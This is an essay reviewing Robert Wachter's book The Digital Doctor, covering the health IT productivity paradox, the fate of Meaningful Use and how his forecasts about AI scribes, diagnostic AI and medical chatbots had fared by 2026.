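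Wachter concentrates on poor measurement and the failure to reorganize work, according to Lean Blog's *The “Productivity Paradox” of Healthcare IT and the ROI Paradox of Kaizen* (2015). McAfee had made the point about reorganizing to him, and RAND's *Productivity Gains from Health IT Must Await Bigger Changes to Health System* (2012) had already applied it to medicine. But Brynjolfsson's third explanation also fits American medicine well. Mark Graban, the Lean Blog's author, thought the book made a strong argument that EHRs are better at billing than at supporting care. If a hospital uses its EHR to document more and charge more, it gains what the insurer loses, and the country saves nothing from that, even in the long run.

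Brynjolfsson also showed why savings from computers are hard to see in national totals. The same arithmetic applies to medicine. The $30 billion in HITECH payments was about 1% of the $3 trillion spent on care in a year. Even a generous return of 20% a year would save $6 billion, or 0.2% of spending, which is too little to detect among everything else that affects the cost of care. Hospitals also spent a good deal of their own money, so the true sums are larger. But the $81 billion a year that RAND estimated could be saved was 2.7% of total spending, and saving that much would have required far more than a good return on software.

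### Costs and deaths

Studies of individual hospitals can pick up smaller effects. Leila Agha used Medicare claims in *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (2014) and found no savings even five years after hospitals adopted these systems. Bills rose by about 1.3%, with little effect on quality. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (2014), David Dranove and colleagues found that costs rose at first almost everywhere. After three years they fell at hospitals in places with plenty of skilled computer workers, but elsewhere they were still higher after six.

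The most encouraging study on deaths is *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time To Mature* (2018), by Sunny Lin, Ashish Jha and Julia Adler-Milstein. (This Jha is not the radiologist who reviewed the book.) They followed 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and counted how many EHR functions each had, such as electronic notes or drug orders. At the start, each function was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher among older patients in the 30 days after admission. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year per function, so the initial difference would disappear in a little over a year.

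That looks like a delayed benefit, but the fall was more than twice as fast, at 0.21 points a year, for functions that hospitals added during the study than for older functions. If maturity were the whole explanation, the older functions should have done better. Perhaps newer software was better, or perhaps hospitals that were improving anyway also bought more of it.

A 2022 review by Ari Bronsoler, Joseph Doyle and John Van Reenen, *The Impact of Health Information and Communication Technology on Clinical Quality, Productivity, and Workers*, concludes that the technology improves outcomes and lowers costs, but the effects are modest, slow to arrive and very uneven.

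### Delayed, or never coming?

People can excuse any failure by saying the benefits will come later, so the delay explanation is useful only if it can be tested. If it is right, results should improve with the years since a hospital switched, regardless of the calendar year. They should improve most at hospitals that reorganized their work, and a hospital that reorganizes without changing its software should also see a gain. If the benefits do not exist, hospitals should have similar results two and ten years after switching. Lin and colleagues' results partly fit the prediction of improvement over time. Dranove and colleagues' results fit the prediction that reorganized hospitals improve most, if skilled computer workers help hospitals reorganize.

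Wachter has a good example of the third. In *A doctor’s prescription*, published in strategy+business about three years after the book, he described a service at UCSF that searches the records of all 800 or so inpatients each morning for the 20 or 25 whose diabetes is poorly controlled. A specialist reviews them on one screen at home and leaves advice for their doctors without being asked. Programmers needed only a few hours to build the screen. Dangerously high and low blood sugars both became about 40% less common. UCSF had owned the EHR for years by then, and the benefit came when someone invented a new way to use it. There is no trial that gives such redesigns to some hospitals and not to others with the same software.

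Better care may not save money. In the same interview, Wachter gave the example of gallbladder surgery, which once meant a week in hospital and now usually means a day, with far fewer deaths. The country spends more on it than before because surgeons now operate on people with mild symptoms whom they once would have left alone. So total spending can't show whether EHRs are worth their cost. A fairer test would be the cost of achieving the same result in comparable patients.

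Brynjolfsson and Wachter (2023) argued in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* that the wait would be shorter this time. Wachter explained in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care* (Colliver, 2023) that the new AI is easy to use and runs on computers hospitals already have, and that hospital leaders are less naive than they were. This is plausible, but if care improves once hospitals add AI to their records, economists will struggle to tell how much of the improvement came from the records themselves.

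### The fate of Meaningful Use

Wachter thought the federal programme's incentives were sound policy and Stage 1 was achievable, but that Stage 2 went too far into telling doctors how to practise. Sinsky compared meeting Stage 2's requirements to solving a riddle. Wachter wrote in *RIP Meaningful Use Born 2009* (2014) that the policy was now doing more harm than good. Some of the programme's own officials partly agreed. The deputy head of ONC, the federal office in charge, admitted to him that Stage 2 had been overly "enthusiastic". David Blumenthal, who had run ONC when it wrote the original rules, says in O'Reilly's *The Productivity Paradox* that he took his "own medicine" when he later had to help a Boston hospital group comply with them.

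Wachter doubted that the government would narrow the programme to interoperability, because he thought bureaucracies were bad at scaling back. He was about half right. Congress folded the doctors' part into a broader payment scheme from 2017, and Medicare renamed the hospital part "Promoting Interoperability" in 2018. But according to CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, hospitals must still be "meaningful" EHR users to get their full yearly payment increase.

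The larger rollback came in October 2026, when ONC cut 14 of the criteria that EHR software must meet for federal certification and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The government expects to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. It had proposed a much broader overhaul the previous December (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

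In 2015 Wachter also predicted that by the end of the decade, people would see the incentives and the early years of Meaningful Use as having helped turn medicine into a digital industry, and that the change would improve care and "eventually" save money. The shift to digital came early. DeSalvo (2016), in *Moving Toward Improved Care Through Information*, reported that nearly all hospitals and three-quarters of doctors used EHRs. Much of this was due to the subsidies. Hospitals that did not qualify serve as a rough control group, and in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017), Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found that the pace of adoption rose by 11 percentage points a year among eligible hospitals and by only three among the others.

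There was less sign of gratitude for the programme. *Death by 1,000 Clicks*, a long 2019 investigation by the journalists Fred Schulte and Erika Fry, described it as botched and collected cases of patients harmed by faulty software. The forecast looks modestly right about care. The predicted savings had not appeared by 2020, but that part of the forecast can't quite be called wrong because "eventually" sets no date.

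### What Wachter thinks now

In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), a podcast interview about his new book on AI, Wachter called the EHR "foundational but not transformative". He said that medicine needed its data in digital form, but that he had been wrong to think this alone would transform care. He also called *The Digital Doctor* "very grumpy".

Wachter's account of why doctors dislike the EHR had shifted too. He thought the tools were not very good, but he now put much of the blame on what they allowed other people to do. Nobody could watch a doctor's work while he wrote on paper, but once the record was electronic, anyone with an interest in that work could monitor it and force him to fill in 32 checkboxes for a quality measure or a better bill. Wachter called the EHR "an enabler of corporate control" and said much of this was not the vendors' fault.

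I think this fits the evidence better than the book's emphasis on design, because foreign doctors spend much less time in the same software. It also makes the remedy less obvious. UCSF's diabetes service works because a specialist can check the work of every doctor in the hospital, and patients are better off as a result.

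## What did the book predict about AI and future care, and what came true?

Chapter 9 of the book, *Can Computers Replace the Physician's Brain?*, opens with two interviews Wachter conducted on 29 April 2014 about the future of doctors. The physician and author Abraham Verghese told him that both diagnosis and counselling need a human being. Wachter also interviewed Vinod Khosla, an investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had predicted that by 2025 computers would displace up to 80% of doctors' diagnostic and prescribing work.

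Wachter refused to dismiss Khosla as a crank, since experts had recently thought driverless cars were impossible too. But he felt obliged to defend his profession, so he told Khosla about the "eyeball test", a good doctor's ability to see that one of two patients with identical numbers is sick and the other is fine. In an edited excerpt (KQED's *Will Computers Ever Be Able to Make Diagnoses as Well as Physicians*), Khosla asks whether the difference can't be measured or whether nobody has measured it yet, and suggests that a rigorous study would find the test much less reliable than doctors think.

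Wachter had better arguments. One was that a doctor must read every test in light of how likely the disease was beforehand, an application of Bayes' theorem. His example is a 68-year-old smoker with diabetes who gets squeezing chest pain while jogging and so has a 95% chance of coronary disease. A normal treadmill test lowers that only to about 80%, which cuts the odds of disease nearly fivefold, from 19 to 1 to 4 to 1. The same cut in odds would take a patient who started at 50% down to about 17%.

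Software can handle that arithmetic better than people can, but getting the facts was harder. A tear in the aorta leaves clues, such as different blood pressures in the two arms, but a doctor looks for them only if she already suspects a tear, so somebody has to do part of the diagnosis before the computer has anything to work on. Programs of the time also had trouble with ordinary notes, where "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

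Diagnostic programs from the 1970s couldn't handle real patients, and by the mid-1980s the field had entered a two-decade stall. Doctors still needed help with diagnosis, though, because autopsy studies still found a missed major diagnosis in about one death in ten.

The new hope for AI in medicine was IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Chapter 10, *David and Goliath*, describes IBM staff backing away from the "Dr. Watson" that newspapers had invented. It also covers Isabel, a much smaller diagnostic program that hospitals in several countries already used. In June 2015, Wachter said in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* that Watson was making some headway but that nobody would call it transformative. Three years later, he told strategy+business that he had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

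### The forecasts

Chapter 27 describes the system Wachter thought medicine could have if it made good choices. He wrote that he could not say whether the changes were "a decade or a generation away", or whether mistakes would derail them. In a later interview with the software company Catalyze, he guessed 10 to 20 years, so forecasts that have not yet been met could still come true. He was bolder in Michigan Public's *Digital Tools For Health Come With 'Hope, Hype And Harm'*, where he expected digital medicine to make care much better in five to seven years. That forecast, which meant 2022 at the latest, was too early.

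| Forecast in 2015 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doctors make notes by speaking, and a transcript appears during the visit | Mostly met for notes; the patient does not usually watch a transcript |
| The EHR suggests diagnoses, and the doctor stays responsible | Partly met, largely through software outside the EHR |
| Far fewer hospitals, most of them in a handful of national chains | Not met on numbers; more hospitals belong to systems |
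| Much hospital care moves to the home | Under way on a small scale |
| A national medical licence | Not met; states have made it easier to get several licences |
| One record, controlled by the patient | Not met; patients can read their records but hospitals keep separate ones |
| EHRs become interchangeable commodities | Moving the other way |
| The market, not the law, makes EHRs open | Law did much of the work |

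Wachter expected many small hospitals to close because they treat too few patients to treat them well. America had about 6,000 hospitals when he wrote, and the American Hospital Association still counted 6,093 in its 2025 statistics. Hospitals did continue to consolidate. The share of community hospitals in larger systems rose from 53% in 2005 to 68% in 2022, according to KFF, a health policy research group. But HCA, the biggest chain, has only about 190 hospitals, or 3% of the total, far from the airline-style consolidation he had in mind.

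It took the pandemic for Medicare to start paying approved hospitals to treat acutely ill patients at home, in November 2020. By 2025 it had approved about 400 hospitals, roughly one in 15, and early in 2026 Congress extended the program to 2030. Medical licensing has changed less. More than 40 states have joined a compact that speeds up applications, but doctors still need a licence from each state where their patients are.

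Wachter also predicted that algorithms would constantly search records for patients about to deteriorate. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis warning at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The warning missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all admitted patients. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues had more success at Kaiser Permanente (*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, 2020), where nurses working remotely reviewed each alert before calling the ward. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower than among comparable patients before the system started. The two systems predicted different things, so they are only loosely comparable, but Kaiser had redesigned the work around its algorithm, as Wachter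 says hospitals must.

He also predicted that analyzing ordinary records would make expensive clinical trials unnecessary for choosing the best treatment. That has not happened, and research on AI scribes shows why trials still matter.

### Who opened the records?

Wachter wrote that successful EHRs would be open because closed ones could not compete, not because of "legislative fiat". He was less sure when he spoke to Catalyze, saying the government might have to force agreement on a common standard.

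Congress did so in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The act prohibits information blocking, which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires them or an exception applies, such as protecting privacy or preventing harm. The act also made the government require certified EHRs to let outside apps fetch data through standard connections, much as an expert panel had recommended in 2014.

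The rules took effect in April 2021 and at first covered a limited set of data, including progress notes, discharge summaries and test reports. Since October 2022 they have covered nearly everything in the electronic record. Hospitals risk breaking the rules if they routinely hold back finished notes or lab results until the doctor has talked to the patient, so most now release both immediately.

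Enforcement came slowly. Software developers and data networks have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation since September 2023, and hospitals and doctors have risked losing part of their Medicare payments since July 2024. When the health department promised a crackdown in September 2025, its inspector general had been able to fine developers for two years but had announced no fines.

Market pressure played some part in the spread of standard connections, since Apple and others wanted the data. But vendors had sold closed systems for decades, and the connections spread after the government required them.

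The forecast that EHRs would become commodities looks worse. Wachter thought hospitals would come to choose one much as people choose a web browser, and that the money would move to the tools built on top. The research firm KLAS found that Epic's share of American acute care hospitals grew from 36% at the end of 2022 to 42% at the end of 2024, when it had 55% of the beds. Epic's size also helps it sell those tools. Wachter told KevinMD that the easiest option for an Epic hospital is to turn on whatever AI Epic builds, because a start-up with a better product may be gone in two years. Standard connections make it easier to take data out of an EHR, but replacing one is still expensive for a hospital.

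The patient-controlled record has stalled for a related reason. In a review of Wachter's new book, excerpted in Free Market Alternative's *The problems with government mandated healthcare technology* (2026), the physician David Shaywitz reports that Wachter sees four steps in digital transformation: digitizing, integrating the data, analysing it and acting on the results. Wachter thinks healthcare is stuck on the second step, integrating the data.

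### AI scribes

The book's best forecast was that doctors would face their patients while software turned the conversation into a note. AI scribes now make this possible, and Wachter told KevinMD that they had gone from an experiment to an expectation in about two years. It is less clear whether they save much time.

In one of the first randomized trials of AI scribes, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 UCLA doctors in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or no scribe. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their time on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those with DAX showed no clear saving. Both scribe groups scored somewhat better on exhaustion and workload. But they used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's time saving came from those visits, their notes took about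 a third less time to write. The doctors also reported occasional clinically significant errors.

In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, Majid Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system an AI scribe at randomly staggered dates over 24 weeks. Time on notes fell by about 30 minutes a day, and a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The clinicians knew when they had the scribe, which could have affected their answers about burnout, though not the time the computer logged.

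The largest comparison is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity With Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Powered Scribes* (2026), by Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues. They followed more than 8,000 clinicians at five academic medical centres, about 1,800 of whom adopted an AI scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent about 16 minutes less on notes and 13 minutes less in the EHR overall. They also saw roughly one more patient every two weeks. The 13-minute reduction is about half of the 28-minute rise in EHR time among Wisconsin's primary care doctors between 2019 and 2023.

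The results publicized by companies and early adopters sound better. The Permanente Medical Group reported that AI scribes had saved its doctors 15,791 hours over about 2.6 million visits, or about 22 seconds a visit (Aaron Tierney and colleagues, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, 2025). Kristine Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) and found that burnout fell from 52% to 39% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a new tool often report feeling better in the first month.

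The scribes probably ease burnout a little, and by more than the saved minutes alone would explain, perhaps because doctors find it a relief to look at the patient. Wachter called them "a single, it's not a home run" in an interview with Tradeoffs. He doubted that saving a few minutes would lower anyone's bill, since the hospital is more likely to add a patient to the doctor's schedule.

### Diagnosis

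IBM's Watson did not achieve this. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston stopped using it after spending $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit, and never connected it to the hospital's new EHR. In 2018 the news site STAT published internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" cancer recommendations. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm, which renamed it Merative.

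The new language models can read messy notes, which answers one of Wachter's objections from 2015. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft addressed his harder objection, about gathering facts, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They built a test from 304 difficult published cases, in which the doctor or the AI starts with a short summary and must ask for each further detail or test. Their system chose its own questions well enough to reach the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues, so the gap overstates the difference in practice.

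In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2025), Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on the records of real patients from a Boston emergency room. Using what staff had recorded when each patient arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, about two-thirds of the time. Two senior doctors reading the same records did so about half the time. However, the model relied on information that people had collected, and nobody acted on its answers.

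Doctors do not automatically do better when they use such a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone beat the unaided doctors by 16 points. A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), randomly assigned 92 doctors to decide what to do next for the patient with or without the model. Those with it scored 6.5 points higher, about the same as the model alone. In both trials, doctors using the model did not score measurably higher than the model alone, at least on written cases.

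The most useful evidence for Wachter's forecast comes from a Nairobi study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025). It compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had an OpenAI model checking their records as they worked. The model showed yellow warnings for minor concerns, red warnings for serious ones, and otherwise no warning, similar to the graded alerts Wachter had wanted. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. Clinicians left many red warnings unresolved at first, but fewer after the clinics added coaching and feedback. The study, which OpenAI helped run, found no clear improvement in the recoveries patients reported.

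In the United States, the suggestions mostly come from a phone. Wachter told KevinMD that two years earlier, every trainee at UCSF would have named the reference site UpToDate as the tool they used. Now they would name OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that answers questions about a particular patient from the medical literature. The doctor remains responsible, as Wachter predicted. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that doctors should stay responsible however accurate AI becomes, because software cannot accept a risk on a patient's behalf or answer for the result (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)).

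Khosla's forecast for 2025 was wrong, however it is read. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports McKinsey's estimate that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care, and even that figure measures what AI could do, not what it does now. Wachter also got a forecast wrong. In the American Hospital Association's *12 Ways Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Health Care*, he named radiology, dermatology and pathology as the fields least likely to survive, but by 2026 UCSF could not hire radiologists fast enough.

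### *A Giant Leap*

In April 2024 Wachter was still undecided about whether AI held more promise or peril for medicine, according to GeriPal, a podcast on care for older people. In his next book, *A Giant Leap* (February 2026), he concludes that it holds more promise. His central claim is that "AI doesn't have to be perfect to be better", which Publishers Weekly quotes alongside his figure of nearly a million Americans killed or severely harmed by medical mistakes each year. He argues that AI should be compared with the care people get now, including the month they may wait for an appointment.

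That standard leads him further than he went in *The Digital Doctor*. In 2015 he kept a doctor in charge of every diagnosis, though he could already see patients asking whether they needed a doctor. In 2026 he told the blog Health Populi that if AI can correctly diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary infection, and the drug is safe, the patient may not need a doctor. He cited a study estimating that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to do everything the guidelines recommend. He also asked whether having a human check the AI's work might make the result worse once the AI is better than the human, and the first of Goh's trials gives some reason to fear that it could. Utah has begun to test the idea of care without a doctor in a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions.

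Kirkus Reviews (2025) liked the book but complained that it "largely skirts the political battles shaping health care". The complaint has merit because Wachter expects cautious professionals, malpractice suits, payment rules and privacy law to keep AI safe. These restrain hospitals but do little to protect someone using a chatbot at home, and how far to restrain the companies that make chatbots is a political question.

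Wachter sees that gap and told KevinMD it was probably the scariest part. KQED reported OpenAI's claim that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health. Wachter still thinks a chatbot beats a Google search, but he worries that patients don't know which of a hundred facts to mention, and that the software answers at once when a doctor would first ask about fever or a stiff neck. Andrew Bean and colleagues found this problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Given ten written medical scenarios, language models alone identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. When 1,298 members of the public worked through the scenarios, those using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using whatever they normally would. The models in that trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

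Wachter also fears that AI will kill someone in a case that makes national news, and that the backlash will set medicine back five years. He points to Cruise, a driverless car company that was out of business within about a year after one of its cars badly injured a woman in San Francisco. Its rival Waymo had built trust over millions of miles with a human at the wheel. He wants medicine to build trust too, by starting with AI scribes and summaries.

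Wachter's argument with Khosla resumed in 2026, when Khosla, his son Neal, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler published a JAMA article on autonomous AI and what would be left for doctors to do. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) conceded that AI would eventually learn to extract the essentials from a messy real case, which he and many colleagues had until recently thought only people could do. But he called the article too "techno-optimistic" because it neglected what doctors offer besides diagnosis and treatment, and the likelihood that patients will keep wanting it. He had told KevinMD in April that this would be the patients' choice, and that nobody had thought the relationship with a bank teller was sacred either.
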